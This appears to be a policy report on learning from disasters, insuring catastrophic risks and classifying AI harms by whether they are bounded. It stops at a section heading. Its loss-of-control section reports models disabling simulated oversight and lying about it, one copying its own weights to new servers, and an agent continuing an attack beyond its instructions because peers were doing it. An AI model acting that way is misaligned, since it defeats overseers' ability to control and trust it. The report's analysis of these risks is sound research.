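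Nuclear utilities also have reason to keep INPO going because a serious event at any plant creates difficulties for the entire industry, as Place told Gallier. Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the utilities is titled *Hostages of Each Other*. Utilities also gain from INPO in ordinary years, because safer plants have fewer unexpected shutdowns. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Spending on flood and earthquake prevention doesn't bring a similarly steady return.

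The navy had no competitors to worry about, so lasting lessons do not require mutual dependence. These cases are also famous, and a systematic sample of disasters might show that other features mattered more.

AI companies resemble nuclear utilities in some ways. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* explains that the oil industry would find INPO hard to copy because it has far more owners, more varied technology, and companies that worry about protecting their methods. The most capable AI models come from a handful of companies that use similar technology, so the first two obstacles are small for them, but secrecy is a larger one. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies and lost little by helping one another, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. A serious incident at one AI company might bring stricter laws for all of them, but it might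 also send that company's customers to its rivals.

### Which reactions in 2026 came from an incident?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI clearly followed from a particular failure. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The ban on Waymo's cars on Californian freeways also followed directly from particular failures.

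The origin of the White House commitments is less clear. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines are for carrying out a voluntary accord that President Trump signed with companies on 29 September, about two months after the Hugging Face attack. But between the attack and the accord, company leaders and more than 1,100 AI employees had also called for slower or more careful development, so the timing alone is not enough to conclude that the attack caused the accord.

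The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the standards exist. If the standards are vague, the audits could become fantasy documents in Birkland's sense. The arrangement is voluntary, like INPO, but there is no evidence yet that the companies will rank one another or share their failures.

Other reactions had mixed or different causes. CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers to stop work on the most advanced models. According to *Claims Journal*, their suit relies on company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings could have been cited even if no incident had occurred.

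### Would a warning shot bring the right response?

Mengesha notes that many researchers expect governments to adopt stricter and more expensive AI policies only after harmful incidents or near misses. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable incident that shows a larger danger is real.

Three Mile Island is the best precedent for the optimistic view that disasters a society survives lead to lasting lessons. The accident did little physical harm, but the industry responded to the possibility of a much worse one, and that response has lasted more than 46 years. The Seveso disaster also led to a law about major chemical accidents in general. Polls show that most Americans already worry about AI, so politicians would probably have public support for a strong response to a serious AI incident.

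The pessimistic view is that people respond to the last event and not to the larger danger. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska, Congress and the oil companies made tankers safer, but they did too little to apply the lessons to deepwater drilling, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. NASA redesigned the booster joint that failed on Challenger in 1986, then lost Columbia in 2003 after a piece of foam insulation damaged its wing. A government could likewise respond to an AI hacking incident by tightening computer security and do nothing about AI that helps someone make a pathogen. It could also treat the incident as one company's negligence and let the other companies carry on as before.

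Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, doubt that a lack of warning is the main problem. They argue that people inside organisations knew beforehand about the hazards behind Challenger and other disasters, but social, political and economic pressures stopped them from acting. If so, another warning changes little unless it also changes the incentives. They also reject the focus on existential risk from hypothetical future AI, because it draws attention away from how present systems fail. But evidence that organisations ignore known hazards is also a reason to worry about larger ones, so someone can accept their history of disasters and still disagree with them about existential risk.

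Warning shots seem to work best when experts already understand the larger danger and have a remedy ready. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor engineers knew what a full meltdown could do. The weapons laboratories had already designed a lock for nuclear warheads when a congressional committee became alarmed at how poorly American bombs in Europe were guarded. For AI, experts agree much less about either the danger or the remedy.

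AI also leaves less time to respond, which is one reason Mengesha wants response plans filed in advance. Europe passed its chemical law in 1982, six years after Seveso, when the plants it covered were still much like those of 1976. A law passed six years after an AI incident would apply to very different systems.

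## Who pays when one loss is too large to insure?

Insurers can react to a new danger faster than legislators can. An insurer that thinks a technology has become riskier can raise the premium, demand safeguards or refuse to renew when the policy expires, usually within a year. But it can do this only for losses it can cover, and some are too large, or too closely linked to one another, for any private insurer.

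### What makes a risk insurable

House fires are nearly ideal risks to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a year, and each fire costs $300,000. It should expect ten fires a year, which cost $3 million, or $300 per house. If it collects $600 per house, it can pay for 20 fires, and the chance of more than 20 is about 1 in 600. With a million houses, it would need only about $330 per house for the same level of safety, because the number of fires would vary less relative to the average.

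This works because the insurer knows the probability of a fire, the fires are independent, and no fire can cost more than the house. If the true chance of a fire were 1 in 500, the insurer would run out of money in 44 percent of years. Pooling doesn't help when one event can cause a loss on every policy. If all the houses stood on one earthquake fault, with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of destroying them all, the expected loss would still be $300 per house, but the insurer would need $3 billion to pay the claims, and each extra house would add $300,000.

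Pooling can also fail when losses are independent, if the tail is heavy enough. Compare an insurer that has one policy with an insurer that has 100 and keeps the same reserve per policy. The larger insurer has 100 times as many chances of a huge claim, but a claim has to be 100 times as large to use up its reserve. Whether it is safer depends on how much rarer such claims are:

| Tail exponent | Claims 100 times larger are rarer by a factor of | Chance of ruin with 100 policies, compared with one |
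|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 631 | About one-sixth |
| 1 | 100 | The same |
| 0.7 | 25 | Four times higher |

The economist Rustam Ibragimov proved a general version of this result in *Portfolio Diversification and Value at Risk Under Thick-Tailedness* (2009). When losses have a tail exponent below 1, each added policy makes the insurer less safe. Researchers found exponents of about 0.7 for cyber incidents, but they counted victims or stolen identities, and dollar losses may have a thinner tail.

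Insurers protect themselves by limiting what each policy pays. Pooling works again once every claim has a maximum, but only if the pool is large enough. Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Johan Walden showed in *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (2009) that insurers may all stay out of a market they could safely cover together, because each would face more risk by entering alone. A central body may therefore have to bring them in.

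Even when pooling works, insurance gives people less reason to prevent losses, because somebody else will pay for them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers reduce it by inspecting customers, charging careful ones less and having customers pay part of each loss. Governments that take over the largest losses can do the same, but do not always.

### Three state backstops

In each of these arrangements, private companies pay for smaller losses and the government has some responsibility for larger ones.

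| | Price-Anderson Act (US reactors) | Pool Re (British terrorism insurance) | US terrorism insurance programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1957 | 1993 | 2002 |
| Individual insurers pay | $500 million per site | A fixed share set for each member | 20 percent of a year's premiums, then 20 percent of the remaining loss |
| The industry pays | About $15.8 billion, shared among reactor owners | A £7.4 billion fund, plus £2.85 billion of cover from outside investors and reinsurers | Nothing in advance, but commercial policyholders may pay surcharges afterwards |
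| Government's part | Congress decides what to do about larger losses | Unlimited guarantee | 80 percent of losses above each insurer's first share, until total losses reach $100 billion a year |
| Expires | End of 2065 | No fixed date | End of 2027 |

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because electric companies would not build reactors, and insurers would not fully cover them, while the possible damages were unlimited. The act caps the total the industry has to pay. If an accident used up the private insurance, owners would owe up to $158 million for each reactor in the scheme, plus a 5 percent surcharge if needed. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* counts 95 reactors, for a total of about $15 billion before the surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a yearly limit of $24.7 million per reactor, so owners would take more than six years to pay in full.

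No American nuclear accident has used up even the private cover. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island. But in 2016 the Japanese government put compensation for the Fukushima accident at 7.9 trillion yen, about $70 billion, which is more than four times the total American cover. If losses exceed that cover, the law commits Congress to consider further relief but doesn't say where the money would come from, so it is a weaker promise than a state backstop.

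A cap on liability weakens the incentive to prevent the very worst accidents, since no owner would pay the full cost of one. But the American nuclear scheme has probably preserved most of that incentive. An owner whose reactor melts still loses the plant, and owners have a reason to watch one another because each may have to pay for another's mistake. Trout and colleagues add that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to the plants themselves and gives discounts for good safety performance.

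In April 1992, an IRA bomb at the Baltic Exchange in London killed three people and caused about £800 million of damage. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, stopped covering terrorism in British commercial property, so the government and the insurers created a shared reinsurer, Pool Re. Reinsurance News reports that it now protects more than £2 trillion of business assets. Pool Re's *Annual Report 26* (2026) states that it pays the Treasury an annual premium for a government guarantee, which it has never had to use.

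Pool Re's effect on prevention is unclear. Its *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) describes a new division that helps insurers and their customers understand and reduce the risk of terrorism. But the owner of an office can do little about where a bomber parks a truck. After another IRA bomb hit Bishopsgate in April 1993, the police set up checkpoints on the roads into the City of London. The government pays for the police and would also pay for the largest losses, so its guarantee at least leaves that cost with the body best able to prevent an attack.

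The American programme followed the attacks of September 2001, which destroyed property worth about $42 billion in today's money. Insurers had covered terrorism in ordinary policies without charging for it, but after the attacks they excluded it. Construction projects stopped because lenders required terrorism cover. A law Congress passed in 2002 requires insurers to offer this cover, and the government shares their losses if the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism.

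Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in yearly premiums has $1 billion in claims from one attack. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $800 million, for a total of $360 million. The government pays the other $640 million. If losses across the industry stay below a threshold, the Treasury must later recover 140 percent of its payments through surcharges on commercial policies. PolicyRisk's *Government Sets $58 Billion Terrorism Insurance Threshold for 2026* gives that threshold as $58.7 billion.

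Unlike the British Treasury, the US government charges insurers nothing in advance for this promise. Insurers collected an estimated $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). No attack has ever triggered the programme, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An insurer that will pay only a fifth of its losses above a certain point has less reason to avoid covering many buildings on the same street, or to charge more for doing so. Of the three schemes, this one gives insurers the weakest incentive for prevention.

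The market still depends on the programme. When the programme lapsed briefly at the end of 2014, terrorism exclusions that insurers had prepared in advance took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*. The Senate voted on 28 September to extend it to 2034, but the two chambers have yet to reconcile their differing bills.

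### What cyber policies leave out

NotPetya led to a long dispute over who pays for an attack by a state. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" and governments had blamed the Russian military. In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, reasoning that the exclusion was meant for traditional warfare. The parties settled in January 2024.

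Since 31 March 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyber attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude failures of the power grid or the internet itself. These exclusions restore the limit on worst-case losses that insurers need, but they leave customers without cover for the largest events. A customer may not know whether it is covered until somebody identifies the attacker. The American and British governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya.

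The state backstops do not reliably fill the gap. Snape (2026), in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*, warns that policy exclusions could leave victims of cyberterrorism exposed despite the federal programme. Most cyber losses do not involve terrorism anyway. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the programme does not suit cyber risk and wants Congress to create a separate federal reinsurer for it. It estimates yearly cyber premiums at just over $14 billion. One fully insured $20 billion event would cost more than that, and on the curve fitted to recent insurance claims, such an event should happen about once in 28 years.

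A federal cyber reinsurer could repeat the weakness of the terrorism programme if it charged nothing in advance. It could improve on that programme by covering only companies that meet a security standard.

### Insuring AI

Insurers may be covering AI risks they have not priced, as they did with terrorism before 2001. In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies written for other purposes, such as cyber and general liability insurance. These policies don't mention AI, and their premiums don't account for it. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

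The report has more than thirty contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, but only its lead author, Cristian Trout, endorses all of it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI and would gain if the report's main recommendations were adopted. The company estimates that poor insurance could cost the US about $200 billion of output over ten years. It got this figure by changing one score in an International Monetary Fund model by an amount it chose itself.

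The evidence on how dangerous AI agents are is mixed. Recorded incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 4.5 times a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80 percent over those two years. But Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour the discount. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, alleging that false statements in AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

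These examples show that AI can cause serious losses, but they are weak evidence of a change in the tail of the loss distribution. When the number of incidents doubles every year, the largest one on record will tend to grow even if the distribution stays the same, as Maillart and Sornette found for stolen identities. Some of the suits may also fail. The stronger argument is that most products rely on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims on thousands of policies at once.

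Insurers have started to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Trout and colleagues think this is sensible for now, since AI agents can fail in ways that those policies never considered, but they want insurers to sell explicit AI cover as well. They expect private insurers to provide limited cover for disasters costing up to about $50 billion and almost none above that. For larger disasters they suggest several arrangements:

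- A mutual insurer, owned by the companies that build the most capable models, would pay for one member's catastrophe out of contributions from all of them. It could also set safety rules and fund research.
- Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors, who deposit the full amount in advance, earn high interest and lose their deposit if a specified disaster happens.
- A government backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act would cover losses above these layers. In exchange, the government could demand premiums and security measures, and it could share results from its classified tests of AI models with insurers.

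The nuclear precedent does not transfer easily to a mutual of AI developers. Six developers would each have to promise $2.5 billion to match the $15 billion that 95 reactors provide, and they might all have the same flaw at once. Still, they would share a strong interest in avoiding a disaster, and a mutual might be more useful for its inspections than for its money. Bonds would probably remain a small source of cover. They provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, and investors know much less about the risk than the developers who would be selling it to them.

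The government backstop could pay for the most, but if it copied the American terrorism insurance programme, AI companies would get free protection against their worst mistakes. Trout and colleagues argue that governments already provide something like this, because they would have to step in after a catastrophe whatever they had said beforehand. On that view, governments would do better to make the promise formal, charge for it and attach conditions.

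### Does a refusal to insure mean a technology is out of control?

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, in *Risk Society* (1986), argued that modern industry creates dangers that nobody can calculate or compensate for. He later made private insurance the test for such dangers. If insurers refuse to cover a technology, the people with the most money at stake do not believe the engineers who call it safe. The test is attractive because it relies on what companies do with their own money rather than what they tell the public.

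The insurance test works fairly well for reactors. Private insurers cover $500 million at each site, but a Fukushima-sized accident could cost more than a hundred times as much. The limit shows that insurers will not risk their companies on engineers' estimates of very rare accidents, which is consistent with Häfele's view that experience cannot confirm those estimates.

But insurers also refuse cover for reasons that have little to do with whether anybody can control the danger. They may lack data, not know how courts will read the law, or fear that one event, even a well-understood one, will produce too many claims. After the September 11 attacks, American insurers dropped terrorism cover within months, then sold it again once the government agreed to share the losses, although terrorists had not become any easier to control. Insurers cover hurricane damage, even though nobody can control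 a hurricane, because they have long records and can spread the losses across the world.

Insurers can also learn to cover a risk that they once found too expensive. In the 1970s premiums for American anaesthetists were rising fast. Malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society pooled claims, looked for common causes and rewarded doctors who adopted safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s, and premiums fell too. This trial and error was possible because each death was a separate, limited loss.

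Insurers' willingness to provide cover is even weaker evidence of safety. They covered asbestos manufacturers for decades before the claims nearly ruined Lloyd's, and they now cover AI agents partly because they have not noticed that their policies include them. Beck's test is therefore best used to prompt people to ask which condition of insurability has failed when insurers refuse. Better data may solve the problem if the probability is unknown, but not if one event could bankrupt every insurer.

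### Losses that no payment can repair

Money can rebuild a factory and support a family after a death, but it can't bring anybody back. Compensation also requires that someone survives to pay it and someone to receive it. If a disaster destroyed a country's economy, a guarantee from its government would be worth little. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that no institution can insure against human extinction. A company that might cause such a loss could never pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make it careful enough.

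Some legal scholars therefore want to charge for the risk before the loss happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, who also contributed to the insurance report, proposes that courts do this through smaller accidents. If an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the accident shows that the same system could have caused something far worse, the court would add damages for the larger risk. With invented numbers:

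- The system had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected loss was $100 million.
- It had a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger.
- The court adds $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because a tenth of $1 billion is $100 million.

The developer then faces the full expected cost of a disaster that will probably never happen. But this works only if smaller accidents come first and a court can estimate the odds of the disaster without past cases to go on. It also conflicts with the aim of making AI insurable, because insurers find large, unpredictable awards hard to price. For that reason, other scholars would limit or ban such damages.

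Trout's earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes charging developers without waiting for an accident. Every developer would pay the government a yearly fee based on the estimated risk of its systems and receive a government guarantee in return. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk under a scoring method that rewards honest answers, and the fees would help fund safety research. A developer could lower its fee by making its systems safer.

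The fee would depend heavily on the estimates. For a $10 trillion loss, a yearly risk of one in a million gives a fee of $10 million, while one in a thousand gives $10 billion. AI experts' estimates differ by at least that factor of 1,000. A rich developer might also pay the fee and carry on, which is acceptable if the payment can make up for the harm, as when a factory pays for the smoke it produces. If nobody could recover from the loss, a government would need the power to forbid the activity as well as charge for it.

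## Which AI harms are bounded per incident, and which may not be?

Most of the AI harms that anybody has recorded so far hurt one person or one company at a time, and insurers, courts and engineers can deal with those. A few kinds of harm might grow until nobody could pay for them or learn from them. Six questions help to tell these apart:

1. Does each harm need a scarce input or fresh human effort?
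2. Can it spread by itself?
3. Would one cause strike many places together?
4. Can people undo it?
5. Does someone or something adapt to the response?
6. Does it disable those who would respond?

Effort, spread and common causes determine how large one incident can grow. Reversal, adaptation and the state of the responders determine whether anybody can stop it and recover. The answers lead to three classes:

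- **Bounded:** each harm needs fresh effort or a scarce input, it doesn't spread, and one cause cannot reach enough people to endanger a society.
- **Heavy-tailed:** it can spread or strike many places together, but people can stop it and repair most of the damage.
- **Possibly unsurvivable:** it could reach a whole society, people may be unable to reverse it, and it may outpace or disable the responders.

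Older cases fall roughly into the expected categories. Harm from a car crash is bounded. NotPetya was heavy-tailed rather than possibly unsurvivable because it spread by itself but its victims could restore their computers. Nuclear war is possibly unsurvivable even though every bomb needs scarce material, because governments have already built thousands of bombs and one order can launch hundreds. Scarcity limits how many people can start an incident, but it no longer limits the incident's size once someone has a stockpile.

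### Eight kinds of harm from AI

In the table, "partly" means the answer depends on the case. The classes describe how bad one incident could become, not how likely it is.

| Harm | Fresh effort or scarce input each time? | Spreads by itself? | Strikes many places together? | Can people undo it? | Adapts to the response? | Disables responders? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice and deaths linked to chatbots | Yes | No | Partly | Not deaths | No | No | Bounded |
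| Fraud | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Bounded |
| Accidents in physical systems | Yes | No | Partly | Not deaths | No | No | Bounded |
| Defect in a shared model | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Heavy-tailed |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Heavy-tailed |
| Biological misuse | Only at the start | Yes, if contagious | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Possibly unsurvivable |
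| Loss of control over capable agents | No | Possibly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Possibly | Possibly unsurvivable |
| Slow loss of human influence | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Possibly unsurvivable in total |

### Harms that stay small one at a time

A chatbot's wrong answer usually hurts only the person who acts on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence, cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions, although leading models can pass medical exams. Families have also sued AI companies over deaths they link to chatbots.

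Whether this harm is bounded depends mainly on how incidents are counted. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the end of 2025. If they all used one model, and a fault in it led to one extra death a week for every 10 million users, 70 people would die each week from a common cause. Each death might look like an ordinary misfortune, so investigators could take a long time to connect them. A large country would survive this, but the incident would be much larger than it appeared from any single conversation.

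AI makes fraud easier because a model can write thousands of convincing messages. Bengio and colleagues find good evidence that criminals use AI for scams and blackmail, but little systematic data on how often this happens or how much victims lose. Fraudsters adapt to each new defence, as ransomware gangs do. Still, victims can lose only what they own or can borrow, and police and banks keep working. It is unclear whether automated fraud could hit enough people on one day to cause a run on banks, which would move it into the heavy-tailed class.

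The limit on harm from a single AI accident depends on what the system controls. The harm from a driverless-car crash is small unless a bad update reaches the whole fleet. The legal scholar Noam Kolt gives the example of a system that is told to reduce the energy use of water treatment plants and stops powering them. An accident like this could affect a whole city, so it belongs with the heavy-tailed harms.

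### Harms that one cause can multiply

Bengio and colleagues warn that AI agents built on the same model may fail together, but find little evidence of this in deployed systems so far. An older precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes how one large sell order and the reactions of trading algorithms wiped almost $1 trillion off American shares, which then rebounded within half an hour.

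That crash was quick to reverse because the losses were in prices, whereas restoring an old model would not undo physical harm. Testing each model separately doesn't fully solve the problem. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that systems that each behave as intended can still cause harm through their interactions.

Attacks on infrastructure can also spread, and the attackers adapt. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in their operations. Bengio and colleagues don't know whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

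Cyberattacks that cause physical damage have taken more effort than those that only disrupt. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but its designers had tailored it to that equipment. The main uncertainty is whether AI will make such tailoring easy enough to repeat at many sites at once. Power companies hold few spare large transformers, so a region that lost many of them could be without electricity for months, and the blackout would also affect its hospitals, police and repair crews. That would threaten a small country more than a large one.

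### Harms that might prevent recovery

In 2001 an attacker mailed anthrax spores in the United States, killing five people and infecting 17 others. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the harm depended on how many letters the attacker sent. A contagious disease removes that limit, since each infection can cause others without further effort from anyone.

The evidence that AI makes such an attack easier is mixed. Chin cites one study that found no support for the idea that publicly available chatbots significantly increase the risk, and a later one that found newer models can give motivated people significant help. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues say it remains hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still limits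 attackers. The size of the harm is also uncertain. COVID-19 killed fewer than one person in a thousand by official counts, and nobody knows whether a deliberate pandemic could kill so many that society would not recover.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require systems that can undermine control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it. In one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers.

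Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems could not cause loss of control, partly because agents failed on long tasks. Their evidence ends in December 2025, when the length of tasks agents could complete had been doubling every seven months. METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), and found that public models complete some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

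The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence about agents' tendencies. Großmann quotes an agent that recognised the attack was outside its instructions and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It is less clear whether agents could keep going once people were trying to stop them, and this is the main doubt.

The slow loss of human influence would happen through many separate decisions to let AI do what people used to do. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust its answers too readily. They found no effect on total employment, but some signs of lower demand for junior workers in jobs such as writing. This is weak evidence for a permanent loss of influence. People have delegated decisions to experts, officials and machines for centuries, and have usually been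 able to take them back.

### How other classifications divide the risks

Researchers have sorted the same risks by origin, mechanism and outcome. Bengio and colleagues sort them by origin, into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread use. This helps identify who should act, but not how large the harm could be, because a chatbot that invents a fact and an AI system that escapes all control both count as malfunctions.

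Chin compares six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from one system or several, and whether it follows a direct path or involves feedback. None of the dimensions measures the size or reversibility of the harm, and Chin assigns no probabilities or severities. Biological and cyber attacks therefore get the same answer on six of the seven dimensions, even though deaths are permanent and a company can restore its data. Chin also classifies the consequences of biological weapons as falling mainly on those directly involved, which does not fit a disease that spreads around the world.

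*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sorts risks by three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of meaningful human influence. It separates these from disasters that people could recover from, so its scheme is the closest to the idea of bounded harm. It also requires separate evidence for the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the impossibility of recovery.

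Their formula for the total risk has two parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe, that such a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss, and that there is also a 0.1 percent chance of a permanent loss without any catastrophe:

- Through a catastrophe: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 percent
- Without one: 0.1 percent
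- Total: 0.2 percent

Someone who considered only sudden disasters would miss half of this risk.

### When bounded harms add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls these two routes decisive and accumulative. On the usual view, an existential catastrophe is decisive. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". On the accumulative view, smaller harms that people usually treat as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold.

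Accumulative harm can be unbounded in total even when the harm from each incident is bounded. Suppose a society's capacity to govern itself and repair damage starts at 100 points, each incident removes 0.1 points, and the society can restore up to 2 points a year. It can keep up with 20 incidents a year, but with 30 it loses a point a year. If it can no longer repair itself below 60 points, it reaches that threshold after 40 years, although no single incident came close to being a disaster.

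Road deaths add up to a large total, but the regulators, laboratories and courts that learn from the crashes keep working. Accumulated harm is more dangerous when it weakens society's ability to correct failures, for example if officials can no longer check the decisions of the AI systems they rely on.

Damage to the ozone layer also came from many releases that were each trivial. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, partly because scientists could measure ozone. There is no accepted way to measure human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki represent it as a number between 0 and 1, but say that this is not a calibrated scale. The accumulative view is therefore hard to test, because it is unclear where the threshold is or what evidence would show that society is moving towards it. Delegation alone would not show this, because a society that hands over many decisions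 may still be able to reclaim them.

### What counts as a catastrophe in American state law

California's frontier AI law was the first of three similar state laws. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most capable models will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

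- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The numbers are conventions. An earlier draft of California's bill set the line at 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. New York first chose 100 deaths (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), then adopted California's definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical. The New York and Illinois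 laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

California could survive an incident that killed 51 people, so the definition's threshold of more than 50 deaths does not mark the point where harm stops being bounded. Chin's example of a catastrophe is several million deaths, tens of thousands of times more. The definition puts both in one category, though companies can set several levels of danger in their own safety plans.

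The definition covers only single incidents and three kinds of behaviour, so it leaves out several harms in the table. If a defective model gave hospitals wrong doses and 200 patients died, this would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under the law, because the model had not helped make a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control. The same is true of the 70 deaths a week from bad advice. The slow loss of human influence involves no single incident. The earlier California draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might have included a long series of automated thefts that each cost little. The final text dropped the last two terms. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

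Some large losses may also not count toward the money threshold. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost about $2.5 billion, but much of that was lost production, which a court might not treat as damage to property.

A narrow definition makes sense because companies can assess a specific event more easily than a gradual trend, and laws on fraud, negligence and defective products already cover many smaller harms. The three AI laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls such transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But regulators who collect only reports of single incidents will have little evidence about whether smaller harms are accumulating.

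### Is "no known ceiling" the same as "no ceiling"?

Three rows of the table are marked "possibly" because the lack of a known limit on a harm doesn't prove that it has none. Igniting the atmosphere with a nuclear explosion was physically impossible long before anybody could prove it. Biological attacks and runaway agents may also have limits that nobody has found yet.

Experts can also underestimate the ceiling on a technology's harm. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, cites this case when discussing Bostrom's idea that some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governance changes greatly. Nielsen calls the opposite idea, that no such technology is likely, the Friendly World Hypothesis.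 He considers the question open and thinks it unreasonable to be confident that Bostrom is wrong.

Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a single hot enough spark could start a planet-wide fire. The inhabitants would have a perfect safety record and would discover the danger only by learning more chemistry.

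Earth's survival through billions of years of random events gives only limited assurance that harm from new technology is bounded, because people who understand a system can search directly for rare, destructive arrangements that chance would almost never produce. AI that speeds up science would speed up that search, along with the search for defences.

Wildavsky warned that people can imagine disasters for any technology, so a harm with no known maximum should be classed as possibly unbounded only if there is also a known way for it to grow. Contagion and software that can copy itself are two such ways. Nobody has identified one for wrong advice, so it stays in the bounded class even though nobody has proved an exact maximum.

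### Do the extreme cases have a plausible path?

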